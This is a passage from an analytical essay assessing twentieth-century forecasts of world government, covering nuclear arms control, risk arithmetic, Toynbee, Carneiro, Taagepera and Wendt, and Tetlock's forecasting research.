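These agreements worked where the Baruch Plan had failed because they required much less trust. Test ban talks had stalled for years over inspection. The Americans said the Soviets could hide underground tests, and the Soviets wanted three chief inspectors who could act only if all three agreed. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests and banned only the kinds that each side could detect from a distance. The 1972 agreements limited missile launchers, which satellites could count without inspectors on the ground.

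The same negotiations produced a treaty that restricted defences against missiles. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might attack without fearing retaliation. Each superpower therefore agreed to stay vulnerable, which preserved the other's ability to strike back and gave both less reason to build more missiles.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had tested bombs before 1967 keep them for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. Russell had expected a great many countries to have the bomb eventually, but most of those that could have built one chose not to, in many cases partly because the United States had promised to defend them.

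No authority enforces these agreements, as a world government could have. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later. The United States withdrew from the treaty on missile defences in 2002, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The agreements did little at first to shrink the arsenals. The American journalist Schell (1982) counted some fifty thousand warheads in the world fourteen years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Deterrence and arms control replaced world government only in that they helped rivals avoid the war it was meant to prevent.

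### Was the world lucky?

Russell's defenders can reply that deterrence nearly failed. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* quotes the novelist Martin Amis's objection that deterrence would have to keep working until the death of the sun.

The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence for this reply. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over the island. The same day American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another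 officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Russell thought Khrushchev's nerve had failed at the last moment. The secret promise, which Russell could not have known about, suggests that both leaders were frightened enough to bargain, as deterrence predicts. But neither controlled what happened on the submarine. Kennedy later estimated the chance of war as between one in three and even.

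How much luck the world would have needed to avoid nuclear war depends on the yearly risk. If that risk is *p* every year, the chance of getting through one year without a nuclear war is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly risk | Chance of a nuclear war within ten years | Chance of 81 years without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 92% |
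| 1% | 10% | 44% |
| 5% | 40% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.02% |
| 26% | 95% | Less than one in ten billion |

Someone who thought nuclear war 95% likely within ten years was assuming a yearly risk of about 26%. If that had been the usual risk since 1945, 81 years without nuclear war would have been almost impossible. Even a yearly risk of 5% would have made it very surprising. But those 81 years cannot show that the risk was small, because at 1% a year the world still had a 44% chance of avoiding nuclear war. The record favours a risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about two to one.

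The Cuban crisis suggests that the annual risk was higher than 0.1%. If Kennedy's lower figure was right and every other year had been perfectly safe, the risk would still have averaged about 0.5%. Kennedy may have exaggerated, but the other years also carried some risk.

The record may also be weaker evidence than the table suggests. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study it, so anyone able to examine the record will find no such war in it. This matters less if most nuclear wars would leave many people alive, as seems likely, because the survivors could see that deterrence had failed.

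Russell's claim of 1961 holds up better under this test than his forecast of 1950. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 95% chance of nuclear war within about three centuries, and any constant risk, however small, makes war almost certain eventually. But if the risk began at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18%. Russell's argument therefore depends on separate states being unable to keep reducing the danger. It also depends on a world government being safer, and such a government could break up in a civil war with nuclear weapons on both sides.

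## Forecasts drawn from long-run history

Russell, Einstein and Burnham expected world government because of the atomic bomb. The British historian Arnold Toynbee expected it because he thought most earlier civilisations had ended up under a single government. Anthropologists and political scientists later tried to predict when this would happen by fitting a curve to several thousand years of political history and extending it.

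### Toynbee's universal state

Toynbee set out his theory in *A Study of History*, whose twelve volumes came out between 1934 and 1961. He compared about twenty civilisations and thought that most had followed the same course. A civilisation grows, then breaks down into a "time of troubles", centuries of increasingly destructive wars between its states. Finally one state defeats the others and unites the whole civilisation in an empire, which he called a universal state. Rome did this around the Mediterranean, and the kingdom of Qin in China. By Toynbee's time the West had spread its weapons, trade and system of separate states over the whole planet, so a Western universal state would be a world government.

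He also thought that times of troubles were about the same length. He dated the Greek and Roman one to the 400 years from 431 BC, when the Peloponnesian War broke out, to 31 BC, when the future emperor Augustus defeated his last rival. For China he counted 413 years, from 634 BC to 221 BC. He suggested, with some hesitation, that the West had broken down in the religious wars of the sixteenth century, which would put its universal state in the twentieth.

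In *Civilization on Trial* (1948), Toynbee treated the political unification of the world in the near future as practically certain. He thought the open question was whether one great power would defeat its last rival, as Rome had done, or nations would set up a world government by agreement, which he urged them to do. He gave no year, but the "near" future of 1948 cannot reasonably include 2026, so the forecast failed.

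Toynbee was much less confident two decades later. In *Peace, Empire, and World Government* (1967), he wrote only that some form of world government might be the one alternative to self-destruction. He now ruled out conquest as a route to it, because an atomic war would destroy both sides. He estimated that the United States and the Soviet Union still held about 90 percent of the world's power, and thought they could create a world government simply by acting together. He hoped that the rise of China would push them to do so before they lost their lead. He admitted that such a "directorate" would be undemocratic, and that persuading the other 123 states to accept it would be even harder than persuading the two powers to cooperate. He set no deadline, and made much the same conditional claim as Russell had in 1961, that mankind needs a world government to survive.

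The two powers did cooperate the following year, on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but each kept command of its own weapons.

Even if Toynbee's pattern is real, it does not yield a single date, because the date depends on when the West broke down. Four hundred years from 1562, when the religious wars began in France, is 1962. Counting from the start of the French revolutionary wars in 1792 gives 2192, and counting from 1914 gives 2314. The Roman and Chinese cases do not help choose among these starting points, because Toynbee picked theirs knowing when the empires had arrived. The Dutch historian Pieter Geyl, who debated him on BBC radio in 1948, accused him of selecting facts that suited his scheme.

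The old empires also differ from a world government because, as Toynbee acknowledged in 1967, none of them was worldwide or permanent. Rome and Han China, for example, existed at the same time and hardly affected each other.

The European history in Toynbee's 1967 article is further evidence against the theory. Since 1494 the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany (twice) had tried to dominate the Western world, and a coalition had defeated every attempt. Toynbee thought Napoleon had nearly succeeded, and that if he had, the world might have united before anyone invented the atomic bomb and people would be sleeping more soundly. But a civilisation that has resisted unification for four and a half centuries may not be following the Roman course.

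*Global State Formation In World Historical Perspective* (2007), by the sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn, Inoue and colleagues, offers an explanation for why no state unified modern Europe by conquest. In older systems, a state on the edge of the richest region often conquered its neighbours and lived on their tribute. In modern Europe the leading states, first the Dutch and then the British, made their money from trade, manufacturing and finance. They had little to gain from ruling France or Germany and much to lose if either ruled everyone else, so they organised the coalitions that stopped Napoleon and, later, Germany. Europeans still built empires, but mostly overseas. If this explanation is right, the leading states of the modern world lack the incentive for conquest that produced universal states in Toynbee's cases.

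### Carneiro's half a million polities

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro produced the best-known numbers for the long-run argument. In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, he estimated that the world had about half a million independent polities in 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 there were 193. He called the trend almost irresistible and said it would clearly end in the political unification of the world.

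Carneiro attributed the trend to war between groups that could not escape one another. In 1953 he began studying the Kuikuru, who lived in an independent village of about 145 people in the Brazilian Amazon. Their farming produced more per acre and per hour of work than that of the Inca, yet the Inca had built an empire of about ten million people. Carneiro concluded that a food surplus was not enough to create a state. When an Amazonian village lost a war, its people could move away and clear forest elsewhere. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow valleys with desert on both sides, mountains at one end and the sea at the other, so the losers had to stay and submit. Victors combined villages by force into chiefdoms, and the stronger chiefdoms conquered the weaker until some valleys became kingdoms. Carneiro found similar barriers around the Nile, the rivers of Mesopotamia and the Valley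 of Mexico, where other early states arose.

The theory gives some reason to expect the trend to continue, since nobody can now move beyond the reach of other states. But it also relies on conquest. Carneiro said in an interview published with the lecture that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. States with nuclear weapons cannot safely conquer one another, and even weak states now seldom disappear through conquest. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, but Iraq held Kuwait for only seven months in 1990 and 1991. The main cause of the long decline in the number of states has become much weaker, and the number has more than doubled since 1945.

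Large polities also tend to break up. A conquering chief usually left the defeated chiefs in office, and they broke away when they could. To prevent this, Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when the English arrived, replaced defeated chiefs with his brothers and sons. A world government would need another way to find loyal governors.

Carneiro gave no date in the lecture, but his two figures are enough to calculate one. Suppose the number of polities falls by the same proportion, *r*, every year. There are 3,504 years between 1500 BC and AD 2005 (the calendar has no year zero), so

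*r* = ln(500,000 / 193) / 3,504 ≈ 7.86 / 3,504 ≈ 0.00224

This is a decline of about 0.22% a year, which halves the number of polities every 309 years. The time it takes to get from 193 polities to one is

ln(193) / *r* ≈ 5.26 / 0.00224 ≈ 2,350 years

The curve therefore reaches a single polity around AD 4350. (It would then carry on to half a polity, a reminder that it describes the past numbers without explaining them.)

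The forecast date depends much more on the modern count of countries than on the ancient estimate. Changing the estimate for 1500 BC to a million polities, or to 250,000, moves the date by about two hundred years. Using the count of 54 countries in 1914, given by the economists Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, the same method would have produced a date of about AD 3400. After another ninety-one years, which included two world wars and the end of the European empires, the forecast date was more than nine hundred years later.

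Carneiro himself said in the interview that a world state, if it happened, would take hundreds of years, "maybe thousands".

### Other curves and other dates

Researchers had been drawing such curves since the 1940s, and many measured the area of the largest state instead of counting polities. The sociologist Hornell Hart fitted S-shaped curves to the growth of political areas in 1948, and the anthropologist Raoul Naroll studied the rise and fall of the largest empires in 1967. In 1973 Louis Marano used the same general approach to project a world state for about AD 3500.

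In 1978, Carneiro himself projected a much earlier date, about 2300. He estimated that there were 600,000 polities in 1000 BC. If that number declined steadily, it would not reach one until nearly AD 4000, so his date requires the decline to keep speeding up.

Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, used a more systematic set of cases, all 289 prehistoric and early historic cultures in a standard reference work. They scored each culture for political integration, meaning how far it joined local communities under a higher authority. Over 12,000 years the scores rose along a quadratic curve, with a larger increase in each period. They extended the curve and concluded that a world state would probably appear by AD 5000.

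The study uses every case in the reference work, so it avoids Geyl's complaint about selected facts. But a quadratic curve has no natural stopping point, and someone has to decide which score counts as a world state, even though no culture in the data had a world state. The researchers acknowledged problems with their method, and their subtitle calls the study an exercise in "archaeomancy", or fortune-telling from archaeology.

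The political scientist Rein Taagepera spent decades collecting the sizes of empires. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, deal with an obvious weakness of simple counts, which treat China and Tuvalu as equals. They use the "effective number" of states, a measure that political scientists developed for counting parties in a parliament. To calculate it, take each state's share of the total, square the shares, add them up and divide one by the result:

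effective number = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

Four equal states have an effective number of four. In a world of three states with 80%, 10% and 10% of the land, the squared shares add up to 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, and the effective number is 1.5. If the same three states have 40%, 30% and 30% of the people, the squared shares add up to 0.34 and the effective number is 2.9. This world is therefore much closer to having a single state when measured by area than by population.

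The measure gives little weight to tiny countries, so the independence of a few islands hardly affects it. India and China each have about a sixth of the world's people, which limits the effective number by population to about 18, however many other states there are.

Both effective numbers have fallen exponentially over 5,000 years. The trend by area reaches one around AD 3700, and the trend by population does so around AD 5000. When Taagepera and Nemčok combine these trends with the growth of the largest states, they get about 4600. A note on their book by PRIO, the Norwegian peace research institute, gives 4616, which is far more precise than the evidence supports.

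They also report that the effective number by population tends to be the square root of the number by area. If this held exactly, both numbers would reach one in the same year, because the square root of one is one. Fitted separately, the two trends reach one 1,300 years apart, which shows how rough the dates are.

| Projection | What it extends | Date of a world state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of polities, with the decline speeding up | About 2300 |
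| Marano, 1973 | Size of the largest empires | About 3500 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number of states by area | About 3700 |
| Constant rate through Carneiro's lecture figures | Number of polities | About 4350 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Both effective numbers and the size of the largest states | About 4600 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number of states by population | About 5000 |
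| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration in 289 cultures | By 5000 |

### Why the curves say little about the next hundred years

The earliest and latest of these dates are 2,700 years apart. All of them are at least centuries away, so none supports the twentieth-century forecasts of a world government within a generation or two. But they are not good evidence against one forming that soon, because the trend over a single century is tiny compared with the ups and downs around it.

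At Carneiro's average rate, 193 states in 2005 would become about 154 by 2105. But Taagepera and Nemčok point out that the number and size of states have often changed completely within a century, and they expect similar reversals in future. They call the immediate future "wide open" and insist that projections are not predictions. In the book's last chapter, *The Future of the Super-Cancer of the Biosphere*, they add that human damage to the natural world could make these projections pointless long before 4600.

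A smooth curve also misrepresents how large states formed. Chase-Dunn and colleagues describe long periods in which the largest states rose and fell without getting much bigger, and occasional "upward sweeps" in which a new state far exceeded all earlier ones. After the Akkadian Empire fell in Mesopotamia, about a thousand years passed before Egypt grew to the same size. Later sweeps around the Mediterranean and western Asia produced the Persian and Roman empires, the Islamic caliphates, the Mongol Empire and finally the colonial empires of modern Europe.

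Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2010), in *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, report 24 such sweeps in five regions since the early Bronze Age, or roughly one per region every thousand years. If they came at random, a region would have about a 10% chance of one in any given century. This very crude estimate is too high for a world state, since most sweeps only produced a state larger than the previous record. Chase-Dunn and Inoue think the trend towards a global state may take a very long time if left to itself. They hoped political movements could bring about significant democratic integration within three decades, but they were proposing a programme for action and did not predict its success.

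A world government in 2100 is therefore possible, but it would come much earlier than the curves project. Someone who expects one that soon needs a specific reason, such as a new weapon or technology. The long decline shows only that political units can become much larger than people once thought normal. Nick Bostrom later used it in roughly this way to argue for an eventual singleton.

### What counts as a polity, and as unification

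The numbers depend heavily on what researchers count as a polity. In 1914 perhaps a million people in the highlands of New Guinea lived in small independent communities that no government had reached. If each community had about 300 members, there were more than 3,000 of them. If a Bronze Age village counts as a polity, these communities do too, and the figure of 54 countries for 1914 leaves out nearly all of the world's polities. Much of the decline in the number of polities may therefore have happened in the last few centuries, as European empires and their successors took control of such places. In that case, a curve with a constant rate of decline does not fit the history.

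Polities are also hard to count because control is a matter of degree. Carneiro describes the chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now the American state of Georgia. Around 1560 one of its subject chiefdoms stopped paying tribute, and Coosa asked visiting Spaniards to help force it back. Whether to count these as one polity or two depends on how much control a ruler must have. The problem also affects modern counts. Carneiro said in the 2005 interview that warlords still ruled much of rural Afghanistan, yet his count of 193 treats the country as one polity. Nobody knows enough about most of the world in 1500 BC to settle similar cases there.

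The curve's endpoint is equally unclear. Governments control force, taxes, trade, law and belief, and some of these could come under a single authority without the others. European Union members share a trade policy but keep separate armies. The medieval Catholic Church had authority over much of Europe while kings fought one another. A curve for trade might reach a single authority long before a curve for armed force does, and the curve for armed force might never reach it.

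Most of the twentieth-century forecasters cared chiefly about the control of major weapons. One government had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine have them now, so by this measure the world has become less united. This series is far too short to extrapolate from, but it covers the power that a world government would most need to monopolise.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Alexander Wendt uses the long decline only as supporting evidence. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that every arrangement short of a world state is unstable, so the world will keep moving until it reaches one. He guesses, with a question mark, that this will take 100 to 200 years, but says his argument doesn't depend on that estimate. He repeated the guess twelve years later in a talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*.

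Even at the slower end of this range, the number of states would have to fall from 200 to one in 200 years, about ten times as fast as it has fallen since 1000 BC. The long decline therefore does not support his timing, though he could still be right, since a federation can unite many states at once.

Part of Wendt's argument, taken from the political theorist Daniel Deudney, is that the more destructive weapons become, the larger a state must be to protect its people. Nuclear missiles can destroy any state in a single attack, so on this view every existing state is now too small. Wendt adds that a system of separate states makes itself steadily more dangerous, because rivalry drives each state to develop weapons that give it a lead, and the others copy whatever works.

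Deudney concedes that this is not enough to produce a world state. Deterrence can make an armed standoff tolerable, as it did in the Cold War. And even if every state would be safer under a common authority, each may refuse to disarm before the others do, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1946. Deudney accepts that states may choose to live with the danger, and according to Wendt, Deudney considers a wider union probable but not inevitable.

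Wendt thinks the missing element is what Hegel called the struggle for recognition. People want others to acknowledge them as persons with rights, and they sometimes risk their lives for it. In his view, unequal recognition doesn't last because those denied it eventually resist. It doesn't fully satisfy the powerful either, since a master gets little from the respect of a slave he considers worthless. When two parties recognise each other as equals, they accept common rules and gradually begin to think of themselves as "we". Wendt applies this to nations as well as individuals, and argues that the struggle for recognition will move the world through five stages.

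| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System of states | Nothing; any state may destroy another | Constant preparation for war exhausts the rivals, or one conquers the other and its victims rebel |
| Society of states | Each other's right to exist, but limited wars are allowed | Wars become more costly, and citizens object to dying in them |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of all disputes | Nobody has to help the victim if a state turns aggressive |
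| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can still leave, rearm and decide to kill foreigners |
| World state | A common authority that can enforce these rights | Wendt thinks it will last |

Wendt allows for skipped stages and long reversals. He says a conqueror could go straight from the first stage to the last if it treated the people it conquered as equals, but an empire that did not would eventually break up.

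The step from collective security to a world state is the hardest to believe, because the great powers would have to give up the right to decide for themselves when to use force. Wendt argues that weaker states and groups, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, will acquire more destructive weapons, and that great powers will then find it safer to satisfy demands for recognition than to live with growing threats. They might, but they could also respond with missile defences, sanctions, better intelligence and separate bargains with the states they fear most. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon three years after Wendt's article, and no great power has since offered to put its own forces under a world authority.

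In the 2015 talk Wendt gave more weight to morality. Liberal democracies hold that everyone has a right not to be killed arbitrarily, and that those who hold power should answer to the people they affect. Yet a sovereign state can invade another country without giving the people it kills there any say or redress. He thinks democracies will find this contradiction increasingly hard to defend. But people can live with a moral contradiction for a very long time, especially when foreigners suffer most of the harm. The argument also depends on democracy spreading everywhere.

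Wendt cited the fall in the number of polities, the integration of Europe and the growing habit of asking the United Nations to authorise wars as evidence that the world was already moving towards a single state. Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, and in 2022 Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, invaded Ukraine and annexed part of it. Wendt can call these temporary setbacks. He also treats the increase in the number of states since 1945 as support, because colonies that won independence gained the recognition he thinks they needed before they could willingly join a larger union. That may be true, but if both a fall and a rise in the number of states support his theory, the number cannot be used to test it.

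Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt leaves too little room for human choice. Wendt was known for arguing that "anarchy is what states make of it", meaning that relations between states depend on how they regard one another and could have turned out differently. Shannon argues that, on this view, a world state is possible, but history can also go backwards and nothing is inevitable. In Wendt's article, people can choose how and how quickly they reach a world state, but they cannot settle permanently on any other outcome.

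The main objection is to reasoning from an end state. Wendt compares the world to an embryo, which develops into an adult unless disease or death intervenes. The comparison weakens the word "inevitable", since a nuclear war could be the equivalent of death. It also assumes that the adult form is known. Biologists know that a puppy will become a dog because they have seen many puppies grow up, but there is only one world system, and nobody has seen a mature one. Wendt admits this is a hard problem and suggests studying how existing states formed and running computer simulations. But existing states formed among rivals, and most kept outside enemies who helped to hold them together. A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions about what states want, but his critics dispute those assumptions.

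## What the failed forecasts had in common

Several forecasts of world government are still open, including Wendt's guess of 100 to 200 years, which cannot be judged a failure until the twenty-second century. The table lists the main forecasts and marks as failed only those whose deadlines have passed.

| Author | Year | Forecast and date set | Type | Result by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
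| Wells | 1901 | Three great unions by 2000, a world-state around 2100 | Prediction | Unions failed, except partly in Europe; world-state open |
| Wells | 1933 | Technicians take over the world in 1978 | Fiction | Not scored |
| Adler | 1944 | A world state in about 500 years | Prediction | Open |
| Einstein | 1945 and 1947 | World government by agreement or conquest, no date | Prediction | Open |
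| Szilard | 1947 | One chance in ten of escaping catastrophe; a world government might take one or two generations | Prediction with odds | Wrong about catastrophe |
| Russell | 1947 | The Soviet Union would give way to an ultimatum, if the West acted soon | Conditional | Untested |
| Burnham | 1947 | War within about ten years, and a communist or an American empire | Either-or | Failed |
| Toynbee | 1948 | A politically united world in the near future | Prediction | Failed |
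| Russell | 1950 | Extinction, barbarism or world government by the end of 2000 | Either-or | Failed |
| Snow | 1960 | Nuclear explosions within ten years unless the powers restricted their arms | Conditional | Failed, on the fairest reading |
| Russell | 1961 | No lasting survival without world government, no date | Conditional | Open |
| Carneiro | 1978 | A world state around 2300 | Prediction | Open |
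| Wendt | 2003 | A world state in 100 to 200 years | Prediction | Open |

Only Toynbee flatly predicted a united world by a time that has passed, and his deadline was vague. More forecasters were wrong about war. Szilard, Burnham and Snow all thought a catastrophe was likely or certain.

### The shared errors

Einstein argued that the world needed a government to avoid atomic war, and by 1947 he was saying that one was certain to come. Morgenthau agreed about the need but also asked whether people would obey a world state. A need leads to change only if the people who feel it can act on it and expect to gain by doing so.

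The forecasters also tended to write about humanity as if it were one person making a decision. In their 1955 manifesto, Russell and Einstein asked whether mankind would renounce war. The decision lay with Washington and Moscow, since mankind had no means of making it, and each government had to guess what the other would do. Suppose each rated joint disarmament at 10, staying armed while the other disarmed at 8, an arms race at 5, and disarming alone at 0. Each should then disarm only if it thought the other at least 71% likely to do the same, so both could go on arming for decades even though they would prefer to disarm together.

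Russell's 1950 list is an example of a forecast that overlooked less drastic substitutes for world government. He was probably right that the armed rivalry of the late 1940s was too dangerous to last unchanged, but he assumed that only a complete remedy would do. Missile submarines and limited treaties made the rivalry safer without requiring either superpower to give up its sovereignty.

Burnham changed his forecast to fit the latest crisis, predicting a single empire instead of several super-states once the atomic bomb appeared. People had reasoned similarly about aeroplanes before the war. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an opinion essay from 2026, quotes a 1932 speech in which the future British prime minister Clement Attlee said that civilisation would be wiped out unless air warfare was restrained. He wanted to put civil aviation under international control. The essay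 argues that each later technological scare has brought similar calls for world government. This pattern is a good reason to doubt that the newest danger will transform politics, but it gives little reason to doubt the danger itself, since bombers killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the thirteen years after Attlee spoke.

Advocacy probably also influenced the dates. A campaigner wants a deadline close enough to alarm people but far enough away for them to act. Snow's ten years suited his effort to persuade the great powers to restrict their arms, since a warning about the next century would have given them little reason to hurry. He may have been sincere, but he gave no calculation to support the date.

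### Is technology easier to forecast than politics?

Wells and the atomic scientists predicted technology much better than they predicted politics. Perhaps technology is easier to forecast, in which case their political reasoning may have been no worse than anyone else's.

One test of this is *The Year 2000*, a well-known 1967 book in which the American strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each forecast on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45 percent received an average grade of at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

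Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, and found a clue in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means chances between about 17 and 83 percent, so they must have given most of the 100 innovations on the first list a chance above 83 percent.

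Accuracy also varied greatly by field. In the abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright reports that about 80 percent of the forecasts for computers and communication were correct, while none of the other eight fields, which included defence, aerospace and materials, exceeded 50 percent. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gave forecasters a steady trend to extend, and Albright asks whether it made computing more predictable.

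Some of the other forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with engineering. One of the four that the panel rated worst was that nuclear explosives would be used for work such as mining and excavation. Both superpowers tried this, but radioactivity and political opposition did much to stop it. Another was that missile defence would be cheap and reasonably effective, which the atomic scientists had been right to doubt in 1945.

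The largest test of political forecasting is a study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and participants gave each a probability. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), reviewing the book, report that he had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Other accounts give 28,000 or 29,000, probably because they count each set of three probabilities once.

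Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Tschoegl and Armstrong are harsher, saying that on some questions the experts often did worse than they would have by calling all three outcomes equally likely. But the questions were hard, and Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the Berkeley undergraduates who took part did far worse than the experts.

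Forecasters' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their experience or field. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" for people who explain most things with one big idea and "foxes" for those who combine many smaller ideas and are less sure of themselves. The foxes were more accurate. They also revised their beliefs more after surprises, by about 59 percent of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs.

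Most of the people who forecast world government look like hedgehogs, meaning forecasters who reason from one big idea. Wells started from the speed of travel, Burnham from the atomic monopoly, and Toynbee from the life cycle of civilisations. But Toynbee and Russell don't fit the type completely, since both had stopped setting deadlines by the 1960s.

Most of Tetlock's questions covered five years or less, whereas Russell was looking fifty years ahead. In a smaller study that comes closer to Russell's task, Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988, and 34 in 1997, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible border changes, including secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the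 last deadline had passed in 2022.

They scored each forecast by the squared gap between its probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Average score (lower is better) | Specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

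Most of these events never happened, so anyone who gave low probabilities would have scored fairly well. The difference between the groups is therefore more informative than the scores. On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat both the other participants and a rule based on how often such events turned out to occur, but their knowledge gave them no advantage on borders. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that both groups were better at predicting which countries would get the bomb within 25 years than which borders would change within five.

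The samples were very small, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. The participants also had only roughly a minute per country. Still, the results count against a simple division between predictable technology and unpredictable politics. Computing had a steady trend and nuclear proliferation had visible weapons programmes, and people forecast both fairly well. World government had neither, and it would have required the largest change of borders and authority in history.

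### Warnings that may have worked

Several of the forecasters hoped to be wrong. A forecast of war can fail because people believe it and act to prevent the war, and this may have happened to some extent. The 1955 manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both alliances discussed arms control privately from 1957. Public alarm about radioactive fallout also helped bring about the 1963 test ban.

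This defence suits Snow, who made his forecast conditional on what governments did, better than it suits Russell. Russell's 1950 list implied that a world government was the only way to prevent a nuclear war, which is wrong if warnings helped to prevent one without a world government.

Tetlock's experts made a similar excuse when their forecasts failed, saying it was better to be safe than sorry. Collins reports that Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for this, and that the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

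Warnings about events that could happen only once or twice are harder to judge. In 1997 Tetlock also asked his participants about nuclear war. Specialists in nuclear weapons gave it a 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. Over a hundred years the two groups nearly agreed, at 40% and 42%. People who thought deterrence was robust scored better only because no war broke out. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. Snow's near-certainty was a mistake under any reasonable scoring, but a forecaster who gave nuclear war a 20% chance in the 1960s could have been right about the risk.

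### Early or wrong?

The forecasters' other main defence is that world government is still on its way. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) calls this the "off-on-timing" defence and describes it as a standard response to a failed forecast. Some of the hedgehogs in Tetlock's study said that his deadlines were too short to reveal the irreversible trends they had identified. Collins replies that they believed in very different trends, so only a few could be right. The same objection applies to world government, since Wells expected an educated elite to run the world, Burnham wanted an American empire, and Einstein wanted an elected assembly.

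Some present-day scholars think the general direction was right. Deudney considers a wider union probable. The Finnish scholar Heikki Patomäki argues in *World Statehood* that new global institutions make further ones possible, but that no particular path is inevitable. Crawford (2024), in *Thoughts on World Statehood by Heikki Patomäki*, shares his hopes but calls a world state "a distant dream". In *The Universal Republic* (2024), Koenig-Archibugi argues that a democratic world state is achievable and could last without becoming a despotism.

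These scholars offer the old forecasters only limited support. A world state can be achievable without being likely, and none of the three gives a date that would make Russell or Toynbee only a few decades early. Koenig-Archibugi also defines a world state more broadly. It must be able to make rules, enforce them and raise taxes, but it can share control of armed force with national governments. Russell would hardly have called that a monopoly of the major weapons. Scheuerman (2018), in *Some Skepticism About World Government-Skepticism*, goes further and treats "stateness" as a matter of degree. He thinks scholars dismiss world government too quickly, but he doesn't see how anyone could predict it with confidence.

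The decades without a world government are strong evidence against the belief that one was imminent, but only weak evidence against a slow trend toward one. Suppose someone in 1950 gave a 50% probability to a world government never forming and 50% to its having a 2% chance of forming each year. After 76 years without one, they should give the second possibility a probability of only about 18%. If the yearly chance had been 0.2%, they should still give it about 46%.

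The date also mattered for policy. Russell was willing to risk a war in 1948 because he believed a worse one would otherwise come soon. If he had expected world government to take five hundred years, and the world to survive until then, he would have had no good reason to recommend the ultimatum.

### Powers that did move above the state

The forecasters were partly right about the European Union. A large majority of its 27 members can outvote the rest on most subjects. Its court has held since 1964 that European law overrides national law, and a central bank in Frankfurt sets interest rates for 21 countries. Most people in 1901 would have found it hard to believe that France and Germany would give up their separate currencies without a war.

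But the members have kept the power that most concerned Einstein and Russell. France alone decides whether to use its nuclear weapons, and any member can block most joint decisions on defence. The Union can fine governments that break its rules or withhold money from them, but it has no army or police force to make them obey. Western Europe also began this union with American protection and a common fear of the Soviet Union. Niebuhr had already noted that the world as a whole has no such outside enemy.

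Outside Europe, states have given up much less. The World Trade Organization's appeals body could rule against any member, including the United States. It stopped working in December 2019 because the US government had blocked the appointment of new judges.

### Who is missing from the list

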